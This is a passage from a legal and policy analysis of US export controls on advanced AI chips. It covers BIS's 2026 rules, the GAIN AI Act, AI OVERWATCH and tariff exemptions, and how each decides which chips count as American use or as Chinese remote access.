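The dispute over the foundry clause will change the result only in some applications. Suppose an applicant wants to make 100,000 H200s for China. IFP estimates that, if memory supply can't grow, this could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s, which use the same type of memory. If those B200s were going to a company in Texas for its own use, the location test and the user test both show a diversion. If the applicant can prove that every one was going to an Irish site with American renters, only the user test shows a diversion, though the headquarters test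 would too if the site's owner were American. This will often be hard to prove, because most AI chips go to the United States and production slots are to some degree interchangeable.

### Four cases

An American cloud company headquartered in Seattle rents every chip at its site in Ireland to European businesses. The chips fail the location and user tests and pass only the headquarters test.

They should not count under any of the four conditions. If the Seattle office places the order, the customer is in the United States, but the use is not, on either reading of "use". If an Irish subsidiary places it, the customer is abroad too. The company could argue that it is itself the end user under the foundry clause because it receives and runs the chips, but this would not help it much, since it does both in Ireland. The Europeans' own needs don't matter either. CNAS points out that BIS protects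 only American supply and does not consider whether sales to China take capacity from allies.

The answer is less obvious if an American software company rents the Irish chips to run a service for European consumers, because the user test could be applied to either the company or the consumers. BIS's list of remote users covers those who rent the hardware, so there is some basis for counting the American company as the user. Mayer Brown describes the same list as covering "ultimate end users", which would point to the Europeans, but the regulation does not contain those words.

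If American businesses rent all the chips at the same site and use them from offices in the United States, the chips still fail the location test but pass the other two.

The chips should not count as American end use for the unit count or the volume cap, because the supplier shipped them to Ireland. They probably also fall outside the delay clause, although IFP's more generous reading is most appealing here. They should count under the foundry clause, because the renters are end users in the United States.

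The same site can be American for one condition and foreign for another, which suits the purpose of the rule fairly well. American renters get some protection against losing future chips, and the applicant gets no extra allowance for China from chips installed abroad. A real site would probably serve both Americans and Europeans, and the reviewer would then need to know the American share.

If a Norwegian company buys AI chips, installs them near Oslo and leases the entire cluster to an American AI laboratory in San Francisco for two years, the chips fail the location test because they are in Norway, but pass the user test because the laboratory is American. They also fail the headquarters test because the operator is Norwegian, though they would pass it if the laboratory took over the servers and ran them itself.

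For three of the conditions, the reviewer doesn't have to decide what "end use" means. The supplier's customer is the Norwegian company, which is not in the United States, so the chips are excluded from the unit count, the delay clause and the volume cap at the first step. The laboratory's lease doesn't make it the customer, because the delay clause covers orders for the applicant's chips and the laboratory has ordered computing time from someone else.

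The foundry clause has no customer requirement, so the cluster can count under it. The laboratory's staff are in California, and if it is training a model, it is clearly the party using the chips.

The outcome can depend on who buys the chips, even when the chips, the building and the users are the same. If the laboratory had bought the chips itself and paid the Norwegian company only to house them, the customer would have been in the United States, and whether the delay clause applied would again have depended on the meaning of "end use". A reviewer should therefore ask who signed the purchase order as well as who signed the lease.

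A Texas company wants H200s for its Shanghai subsidiary, whose own engineers will use them. This counts as American end use under the headquarters test, but not under the location or user tests.

The China policy applies to the sale even though the Shanghai subsidiary is American-owned, because the subsidiary is an end user located in China. Its chips are exports to China and count toward the volume cap.

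Under the headquarters test, the same chips would also count as American use, so they would appear on both sides of the calculation. Every 100 chips sent to Shanghai would use up 100 chips of the cap and raise it by 50 for the next application. BIS can hardly have intended that, and it is probably the clearest practical reason to reject the headquarters test for the volume cap.

If the parent company's engineers in Texas used the Shanghai cluster remotely, it would pass the user test. That still wouldn't help under the foundry clause, because the Shanghai chips are the export, and the clause covers whether producing them takes capacity away from American users.

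### Outcomes

Applied uniformly, the three tests give these results:

| Case | Location test | User test | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company's Irish site, European renters | No | No | Yes |
| American company's Irish site, American renters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norwegian operator's site, leased to an American laboratory | No | Yes | No, unless the laboratory runs the servers |
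| American company's Shanghai subsidiary | No | No, unless staff in the United States use the chips remotely | Yes |

No single test is the best reading of all four conditions. Until BIS issues guidance, the wording best supports the following:

| Condition | Best-supported reading | Strength of support | Which of the four cases count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit count | Location test | Strong: BIS counts chips "shipped to" customers in the United States for end use there | None |
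| Volume cap | Location test | Strong: same wording, and BIS also counts the Chinese side by place | None |
| Delay clause | Location test | Moderate: same phrase as the cap, but IFP would admit some offshore chips | None, though the Irish site with American renters is arguable |
| Foundry clause | User test, plus operators in the United States | Moderate: BIS requires only "end users in the United States" | The Irish site with American renters and the Norwegian site |

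## How other American rules and bills decide which chips count as American

Other recent rules and bills also separate American chips from foreign ones, using different tests. None of them controls how a reviewer reads the January 2026 rule, but they show how officials and legislators change their wording depending on whether they want to help American companies wherever those companies build or want the chips inside the country.

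### Limits on building abroad

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country but gave trusted buyers several ways to avoid applying case by case. The broadest was "universal" validated end-user status (here, the universal authorisation), which let a large cloud company build data centres in most of the world. Companies headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 close allies, including Ireland and Norway, could apply for it.

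A holder headquartered in the United States had to respect three limits, each a share of its worldwide TPP:

- At least 50 percent had to be in the United States.
- No more than 25 percent could be outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside that group.

Under the authorisation, a Seattle cloud company with one million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put the rest in Ireland. Alternatively, it could have sent up to 250,000 to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, but no more than 70,000 to each, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use the whole allowance. The authorisation did not cover China or other embargoed countries.

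BIS decided who could hold the authorisation based on where a company was headquartered, and applied the limits based on where the chips were. The percentages did not depend on who rented the chips, so chips in Ireland that served American customers counted against the company's foreign allowance just as much as those that served Europeans.

The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that sending advanced models or chips to any foreign destination raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. But it also concluded that American developers "may need to build large clusters" abroad to keep their lead, and may need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. The percentages were a compromise that let American companies expand abroad while keeping at least half of their computing power at home.

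This history offers support for both sides of the argument about offshore capacity. A year before the January 2026 rule, BIS treated an American company's chips in Ireland as foreign capacity to be limited, which favours the location test. It also accepted that such chips can support American leadership, which favours a broad reading of "capabilities" in the January preamble. The limits are the better guide to how BIS counts chips because they were binding, while the remarks about leadership were only part of the explanation.

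The rule's 50 percent limit applied to companies that operate data centres, not to chipmakers. CSIS's *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, mistakenly describes the rule as intended to make American chip companies keep half of their production for domestic users. The limit also differs from the 50 percent in the volume cap, because it let an operator place one chip abroad for every chip at home, rather than one for every two.

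Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. There is therefore no record of how BIS would have checked an operator's percentages.

### Who counts as a United States person

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, focused on the buyer instead. Its sponsors wanted chipmakers to offer advanced chips to "United States persons" before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the main text, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), with five colleagues from both parties. John Moolenaar sponsored a similar bill, the U.S. House's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

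Neither bill contains a definition of "United States person", although the whole scheme depends on the term. Both would have added a section to part I of the Export Control Reform Act, so that law's definition would have applied. In the U.S. Code, it covers three groups:

- citizens, nationals and certain immigrants, such as permanent residents
- a company or other legal entity "organized under the laws of the United States", a state, a territory or the District of Columbia
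- "any person in the United States"

This resembles the headquarters test, but it depends on the buyer's own legal identity rather than its parent's. A Seattle company that orders chips for Dublin is a United States person. If its Irish subsidiary places the order, the buyer is an Irish company outside the United States and probably does not qualify. A Norwegian group's Delaware subsidiary does qualify. On the wording alone, a Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary does too, because neither bill excludes foreign-owned buyers from the priority.

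In the part of the same law on foreign boycotts, Congress defined the term to include foreign subsidiaries that an American company controls in fact, but it did not do so in the part that GAIN would have amended.

The bills also did not require the American buyer to use the chips in the United States. They would have protected a Seattle company's order of chips for use in Ireland as much as its order for use in Ohio. On the better reading, the delay clause in the January 2026 rule protects only the Ohio order.

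That difference may be deliberate. Senator Jim Banks said in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the administration had incorporated GAIN's "core principles" into the H200 rule. If BIS consulted the bill when drafting the rule, it replaced a phrase that would have protected Americans building abroad with one that twice mentions the United States as a place. But Banks was claiming credit for a policy he did not draft, so his statement is only modest evidence of what BIS intended.

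### How the priority would have worked

Under the Senate bill, a seller seeking a licence for a Chinese customer would first have had to give American buyers a right of first refusal:

1. The seller publishes a notice that lets United States persons ask about buying the chips.
2. They get at least 15 business days to enquire and to request some or all of them.
3. The seller gives preference to any United States person who makes a request and takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of making it.

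The process could take 30 business days, or about six weeks, if an American buyer waited until the last day to make a request. Suppose the seller planned to send 10,000 chips to Shanghai and a Texas university asked for 2,000 of them. The university would have priority if it acted quickly enough. The seller could then apply to export the other 8,000 if it met the remaining conditions.

The seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests, and that it could not reasonably foresee the export causing one or reducing "critical production capacity" for United States persons in the next 12 months. These promises would have covered orders for comparable products that share a production process, infrastructure or supply, so an order for a newer chip could block the export of an older one. The seller couldn't have offered foreign buyers better prices or terms than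 American buyers. BIS would have had to deny any application without the certification.

The senators defined a backlog more precisely than BIS defined a delay. A request counted only if a purchase order, an enforceable contract or a similar commercial document specified the quantity, price and delivery time. Reviewers of H200 applications could reasonably ask for the same documents, because such documents separate firm orders from expressions of interest. But the definition also relied on "commercially standard" lead times, which leaves the same uncertainty as the January rule's "normal lead times".

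### The exemption for trusted companies abroad

GAIN would also have made it easier for some American companies to build overseas. A "trusted United States person" could have sent chips to any country that was not a country of concern without the licences that two sections of the EAR require, as long as it kept the chips under its "ownership and control" once they were running.

To earn that status, a company would have needed security measures against diversion and an annual audit or attestation. Owners based mainly in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of it. It also could not install a majority of its total TPP outside the United States, a limit similar to the 50 percent floor in the AI Diffusion Rule.

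The exemption therefore depended on both the buyer's identity and the location of its whole fleet. A Seattle company could have rented all its Irish chips to Europeans and still qualified if it kept control of them and had at least half of its capacity in the United States. A Norwegian company that leased its cluster to a San Francisco laboratory would not have qualified, because the laboratory would not own the chips.

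The exemption gives little support for counting offshore chips towards the volume cap. It was meant to decide whom the government could trust with chips abroad. The drafters still classed those chips as outside the United States and limited them for that reason.

### From GAIN to AI OVERWATCH

Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an earlier version of GAIN in September 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. That text, the Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025), would have required sellers to publish the price and quantity of each planned sale. In the November bill, the senators dropped this requirement and protected customer names, contract terms, delivery schedules and prices from public disclosure.

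The Senate passed its NDAA with GAIN in it on 9 October 2025. The House version had no equivalent, and negotiators from the two chambers then had to reconcile the two versions (MacKenzie, *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*). They left GAIN out of the final act, and Congress has not passed either of the separate bills.

Banks introduced another bill in April 2026, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which drops the public offer to American buyers. Instead, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, with a set of certifications and the analysis behind them. The government would certify the effect on American supply, which the applicant does under the January 2026 rule.

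Two of those certifications use different tests of what is American:

- **Availability.** Approving the licence will not harm the US defence industrial base, including the availability of chips "for United States persons". This depends on who the buyer is, as in GAIN. It expressly covers major components such as high-bandwidth memory, which the January rule's term "foundry capacity" may not.
- **Installed capacity.** Approving the licence will not harm the American lead in "total nationally installed processing power capacity" over the country concerned. This is a location test applied to both countries.

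The capacity comparison counts chips by location, so it would exclude a Norwegian cluster leased to an American laboratory from the American total and a Malaysian cluster rented by a Chinese company from the Chinese total. An American company's order for the same Norwegian site could still matter under the availability certification, because the company is a United States person. The senators apparently saw no contradiction in measuring access by buyer and national capacity by location, so a reviewer need not assume that "American" has one meaning throughout the January rule.

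The bill would make BIS require a licence if the recipient is located in a country of concern, such as China, or if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one.

The April text would also have cancelled existing licences for such recipients and then required BIS to deny new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress a national AI strategy. The text has since changed. When the bill was added to the Senate's defence bill in July, Senator Jim Banks described an 18-month extension of the ban on the most advanced chips and a certification that exports will not "divert global foundry capacity". The April certification on availability does not mention foundries.

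The bill is now close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the final NDAA. His was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Five days later the House produced its text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the export controls within days.

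A reviewer handling an H200 application should therefore check whether the enacted version preserves existing licences, whether it requires BIS to pause approvals, and whose supply BIS must certify.

### Does priority for American buyers help?

GAIN's critics argued that the promises it required from sellers were too vague to keep safely and would reduce American chipmakers' sales. *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, makes both points. A seller might honestly fail to foresee a backlog, and a regulator could decide a year later that it had been obvious. Chipmakers also depend on other companies' factories, so a backlog could develop for reasons outside their control.

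According to the commentary, if an American can take the chips at the last minute, a Chinese company will offer less for them or turn to a supplier that faces no such rule. CSIS adds that paperwork could also slow deliveries to American customers, and calls the bill protectionism because it would have rationed even older chips that Howell considers no threat to national security.

Both think tanks also doubted that American buyers were short of chips. Howell quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Brookings points to electricity as the constraint. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been "short the space or the power", not chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, also named power as a possible bottleneck, but thought chips might become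 the bottleneck later.

Supporters, by contrast, described a shortage. In the September amendment, Banks and Warren wrote that demand "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that because chips are scarce, every advanced chip sold abroad is one that the United States can't use (MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US First AI Chip Sales Provision*).

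Carson's claim is too strong as a general rule, because an exported chip is a loss to American users only if one of them would have bought it, or another chip made with the same manufacturing capacity, and had the electricity to run it. But the claim that there was no shortage has become hard to defend, since by early 2026 cloud companies were reporting that they could not meet demand. Demand for computing can go unmet for lack of electricity as well as lack of chips, so a reviewer still needs evidence about the particular product.

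The critics' arguments also weaken each other. If American buyers already had all the chips they wanted, few would have used the right of first refusal, and sellers would have lost little beyond a few weeks of waiting. The bill could have diverted many chips from Chinese customers only if Americans wanted to buy them. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, and it also applies to the January rule, where BIS used similar language about lead times and forecasts.

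If power is the main constraint on building in the United States, American companies have more reason to build in places like Norway. GAIN would have protected their chip orders for those sites. The January rule does not protect those orders under the location reading of the delay clause, so it may give the least protection to the companies that have the most trouble finding power at home.

### The tariff exemptions for domestic use

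The proclamation behind the January 2026 tariff on H200-class chips exempts chips imported for:

- use in US data centres
- repairs or replacements carried out in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- use by start-ups in the United States
- consumer applications in the United States, outside data centres
- civil industrial applications in the United States, outside data centres
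- use by the US public sector
- other uses that the Commerce Secretary finds will strengthen the American technology supply chain or domestic manufacturing

The data centre exemption depends almost entirely on location. It covers chips for a Singaporean company's servers in Virginia but not chips for an American company's servers in Ireland. Chips that pass through the United States on their way to Ireland would have to qualify for an exemption in some other way. Most chips bound for Ireland never incur the tariff, because they go there directly from factories in Asia. A tariff applies only to goods that enter the country, so the drafters had little reason to consider offshore use.

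The start-up and public-sector exemptions depend partly on who uses the chips, but an importer needs an exemption only if it brings the chips into the United States.

An importer claims an exemption by entering the tariff code for the exempt use in its customs declaration. General customs law requires the importer to take reasonable care over the declaration and to keep supporting records, normally for five years. For a data centre, the natural evidence would be a purchase order, the site address, and delivery and installation records. The importer makes its claim at the border, before the chips are running, so the declaration records only their intended use.

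These declarations could still help a reviewer test an applicant's American total. H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China incur the duty, while those bound for a data centre in Virginia should enter under an exemption. If an applicant counts 200,000 imported H200s as shipped for American end use but the customs records list exempt entries for only 120,000, the applicant should explain the other 80,000. The gap may be innocent, since chips that arrived before the tariff took effect would have needed no exemption. The servers may also have entered under another company's name, in which case the applicant would have to get the records from its customer.

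### Which test suits which purpose

| Instrument | Test | Purpose behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, universal authorisation | Headquarters for eligibility, location for the limits | Let trusted companies expand abroad but keep at least half of American operators' capacity at home |
| GAIN, priority for buyers | Buyer's legal identity or presence in the United States | Stop American buyers from waiting behind Chinese ones |
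| GAIN, trusted companies | Legal identity, ownership and control, plus a location limit | Make overseas building easier without moving most capacity abroad |
| AI OVERWATCH, availability | Buyer's legal identity or presence in the United States | Protect American access to chips and components |
| AI OVERWATCH, installed capacity | Location | Compare the computing power inside two countries |
| Tariff exemptions | Location, with some limits on type of user | Tax chips that pass through the country but spare those that stay |

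Legislators look at who is buying the chips when they want to help American companies compete for them. They look at who owns and controls a company when deciding whom to trust with chips abroad, and BIS took much the same approach with the exemption for US-headquartered companies in the November 2026 rule. Legislators count the chips inside the country when they want to measure or build up national capacity.

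The volume cap belongs with the measures of national capacity because BIS uses it to keep China's supply of a chip in proportion to America's, which supports using the location test for the cap. BIS limited the delay clause to end use in the United States, and that limit applies even though the clause has the same aim as GAIN's priority.

None of these instruments counts a chip as American because an American rents it. Drafters have tracked remote users mainly to keep Chinese companies and other restricted parties away from chips, as BIS did with the list of cloud customers in the January rule. The user test therefore has less precedent than the other two, which somewhat weakens the case for applying it to the foundry clause. GAIN partly supports the test, because its promise about production capacity protected United States persons wherever their chips would run. But it protected companies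 that buy chips, and a laboratory that only rents them in Norway would still have depended on the priority given to whoever bought them.

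## How the November 2026 rule treats remote users and American-owned data centres abroad

For seventeen years, BIS held that a company renting out computing power exports nothing when a customer logs in. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. In the November 2026 rule, BIS tried to stop this by putting a condition on the chips rather than on the rental. The rule also favours American companies that build data centres abroad, but this depends on who owns the data centre, not on who uses it.

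### Renting was not exporting

In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to grid and cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines. BIS answered in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers also did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

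A provider that sent controlled software or technical manuals to a customer was still exporting them. An American provider also needed a licence if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

In the opinion, BIS considered computers that had left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. It said this condition still applied when the computers were in a data centre, but dropped it for pooled systems, where nobody could tell which computer a customer was using. The 2026 rule avoids this difficulty by counting the total computing power a data centre provides to certain customers, so it no longer matters which computer does the work.

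The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers run on a provider's servers without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even if the customers were foreign governments. It called those customers "government end users", which gives the user test a little support because it treats people as end users of software that never left the server. But the opinion concerned only software, and its conclusion did not depend on the phrase.

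The software industry relied on both opinions. The trade group BSA (2023) quoted them in comments to BIS on an earlier round of chip controls. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the November rule "materially narrows" the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

### The new licence requirement for data centres

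The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the existing licence requirement for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 is an end-user control, which depends on who receives the chips. The new section 744.24 of the EAR is an end-use control. It requires a licence if the exporter knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to such companies, whoever owns the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this "a logical extension of existing controls".

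The requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country. It depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a site in Norway can need a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

Under section 744.24, BIS reviews applications involving Chinese data-centre tenants case by case. It applies a stricter standard, a presumption of denial, to a Chinese company that wants to own H200s at a subsidiary in Thailand.

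BIS now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules refer to AI. In a footnote, it attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and explains that the new term replaces the old one. "Advanced SI semiconductors" are therefore advanced AI chips, not a new and more powerful class of chip.

### What counts as knowledge

In the EAR, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Suppose an operator in Malaysia tells its investors that it expects to rent most of a new site to Chinese AI companies. A supplier that has read this can't plead ignorance, even if the operator's purchase order doesn't mention the tenants. The mere possibility that some future tenant will be Chinese would presumably not count as knowledge.

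Morrison Foerster explains that BIS assesses the exporter's knowledge at the time of the transaction. BIS also expects chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control. For data centres, this largely reverses the 2009 advice.

### The threshold in chips

A "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. That is below the limit of 21,000 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set in the January rule. The conversion is then:

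*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips*

At eight chips per server, this is about 95 servers. About 380 newer chips, each with twice the TPP, would reach the threshold.

The threshold is very low for a large data centre. A site with 100,000 H200s could cross it by renting less than 1 percent of them to Chinese companies. Several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, some 13 times the threshold.

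The threshold applies to the computing power these customers can use, not to the size of the site. The 100,000-chip site is unaffected if it has no such customers, while an 800-chip site needs a licence if a single Chinese company rents all of it.

TPP measures speed and doesn't account for how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H200s for a weekend would exceed the threshold, while one that rents 500 for a year would not, even though the second company would get about 90 times as much computing. Unless BIS adds a minimum period, the rule will burden operators over short rentals and miss long, smaller ones.

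It's also unclear whether operators should add together the computing power they supply to several small customers. In its summary of the rule, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed places, but in its explanation of the control it refers to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H200s at one site, they exceed the threshold together but not individually. Adding them together is the safer reading, and Morrison Foerster also uses the plural when describing the control.

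### Linked sites and later changes of use

An operator can't avoid the control just by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rents 400 H200s in Johor and 400 in Singapore from one operator would have a total of about 12.6 million TPP if the sites are linked, or about 6.3 million at each site if they are not.

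Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. An operator might also spread one Chinese customer's computing across unconnected sites to stay below the limit. That would make it harder for the customer to train a single large model on all the chips, which may partly explain the distinction.

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use within a foreign country can count as a "transfer (in-country)" and need a licence just as an export does. If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after receiving its chips, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

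Suppose the cluster in Norway that a British operator rents to a Californian start-up has more than 760 H200s. If a Chinese laboratory takes over the whole cluster from the start-up, the operator needs a licence. If a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent takes it over instead, section 744.24 does not apply, even though the chips no longer serve an American customer. BIS has given itself a way to police a change to Chinese use, but not a loss of American use.

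Morrison Foerster adds that the usual *de minimis* exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content does not apply. A supplier therefore can't avoid the control by building the chips into a server abroad.

### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security as training or running advanced models.

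This makes the workload part of the legal test. The operator of a data centre in Norway could rent 2,000 H200s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations without a licence under section 744.24, but would need one if the retailer switched 800 of them to training a language model. The chips and the customer would be the same, and the bill might be too, so the operator would have to know what the customer was running. The exception applies only to the data-centre control, so a non-American operator in Malaysia would still need a licence because of the country.

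### The deadline for existing services

Data centres that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

The deadline is tight because BIS requires operators to obtain a licence in that time, not just apply for one. Taking a disputed application through every stage of review can also take 90 days, or longer if the review clock is paused. An operator that applied in December could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own.

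BIS had been more relaxed in May. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, quotes guidance that "bona fide operators of data centers" did not have to stop using or servicing advanced chips "until further notice from BIS", and notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The November deadline may serve as that notice for operators with large Chinese customers.

A separate 30-day grace period, with conditions, protects some shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

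### Chips inside the United States

Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. It does not cover shipments from an American supplier to a data centre in Virginia, so it does not apply when a Chinese company rents 1,000 H200s there. Under the location test, those chips would count as American use in the volume cap, so the applicant could sell another 500 to China.

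Congress has considered a broader approach. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl. Introl says the bill aims to close the loophole for rented chips. The bill would let BIS control remote access directly, without having to attach a condition to a shipment or transfer of hardware.

### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

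The rule's second main control requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, five countries that BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Ireland and Norway are not on the list, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

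The rule exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent from needing a licence for the destination, so a Seattle cloud company can equip a site in Johor without one, and so can its Malaysian subsidiary. The subsidiary's place of incorporation doesn't matter under the rule, though it probably would have under the GAIN AI Act.

Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exclusion requires monthly reports, which the American companies file. Morrison Foerster instead places the duty on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. On that reading, Nvidia would report if it shipped directly to the Seattle company's site, while a Taiwanese server maker would report if it sent the finished machines.

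The reports should give BIS a regular record of chips going to American companies in these countries. A reviewer of a China application could compare this record with the applicant's count of chips shipped for end use in the United States, which should not include chips reported as delivered to Johor.

The exclusion covers only the five countries. The rule also restores an older licence requirement for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the exclusion does not apply to data centres that American companies build there.

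The rest of the rule has less to do with American supply. BIS gave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that certain customers' designs are not controlled data-centre chips. Its repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule also removed a control on model weights.

### Chinese customers count, American customers do not

When BIS looks for Chinese use, it looks past the operator to the companies that rent the computing power, and past those companies to their parents. When it looks for an American connection, it stops at the company that receives the chips. The difference is easiest to see when the same renters appear at different sites. In each case below, the renter uses more than 760 H200s to train a model:

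| Site and operator | Renter | Licence needed because of the country? | Licence needed because of the renter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Seattle company | Californian laboratory | No, with reports | No |
| Malaysia, Seattle company | Chinese laboratory | No, with reports | Yes |
| Malaysia, British company | Californian laboratory | Yes | No |
| Malaysia, British company | Chinese laboratory | Yes | Yes |
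| Norway, British company | Californian laboratory | No | No |
| Norway, British company | Chinese laboratory | No | Yes |

American ownership does not exempt an operator from section 744.24. The Seattle company can send chips to Malaysia without a licence for the destination, but it needs a licence under section 744.24 if it fills the site with Chinese customers.

The British company has to apply for a licence even if its customers are American. BIS describes no exclusion for foreign-owned sites that serve Americans, and neither Morrison Foerster nor Wiley reports one. The company can mention its Californian customer in its application, and a reviewer may give that some weight.

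The British company could try arguing from the text that the Californian laboratory is an American end user and that the exclusion therefore applies. Morrison Foerster summarises the exclusion as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users", and BIS called cloud customers "remote end users" in the January rule.

The argument is weak. Under the EAR's general definition, an end user must receive the item, and the laboratory receives only computing time. The summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also refers to chips "destined to" American companies, which describes a delivery. The two rules had different drafters, so it is risky to assume that a phrase in the January rule means the same thing in the November rule. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it.

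If the laboratory instead bought the chips itself and paid the British company to house them, it would be the party receiving them, and the exclusion should apply. It could also rent from an American cloud company in Johor. The rule therefore encourages American laboratories that want capacity in these countries to avoid foreign operators.

The exclusion is therefore poor evidence that a chip serves American users, since the Seattle company keeps the exclusion even if none of its renters are American. An applicant who cites it as proof of American end use under the January rule has shown only who the buyer is.

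### The government's reasons

BIS argues that computing power on this scale can train and run models that support foreign military and intelligence work, such as cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese company gets much the same capability from a rented cluster as from one it owns, so a control that covers only ownership leaves an obvious gap. This is a good argument for looking at Chinese remote users, and BIS could make it without deciding whether American remote users deserve any preference.

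BIS has a different reason for the five-country requirement. It worries that chips will go missing or end up with someone other than the declared buyer. Johnson reports suspicions that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Singapore-based Megaspeed may have gone to China. If the concern is smuggling, it makes sense to ask who has custody of the chips, because an American owner might be able to stop someone from removing servers in Johor, while an American customer logging in from California can't. But BIS doesn't compare diversion rates at American and foreign-owned sites, so the exclusion rests on a presumption about American companies.

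BIS has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Companies involved in the evasion could be added to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods.

### Objections from industry and Malaysia

Morrison Foerster, which advises companies affected by the rule, objects to what it calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. The objection has some force because an operator could reasonably have relied on the 2009 opinion. The firm also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for public comment.

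Johnson reports that the Commerce Department used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without prior notice and comment, so companies had no chance to raise these points beforehand. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who criticised the rule's authorship: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Neither complaint shows that the policy is wrong, but comments often catch unclear terms such as "an entity".

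Malaysia has a lot at stake. Its data centres have attracted nearly US$100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing attracted RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and warns that projects counting on Chinese demand for AI are now at risk.

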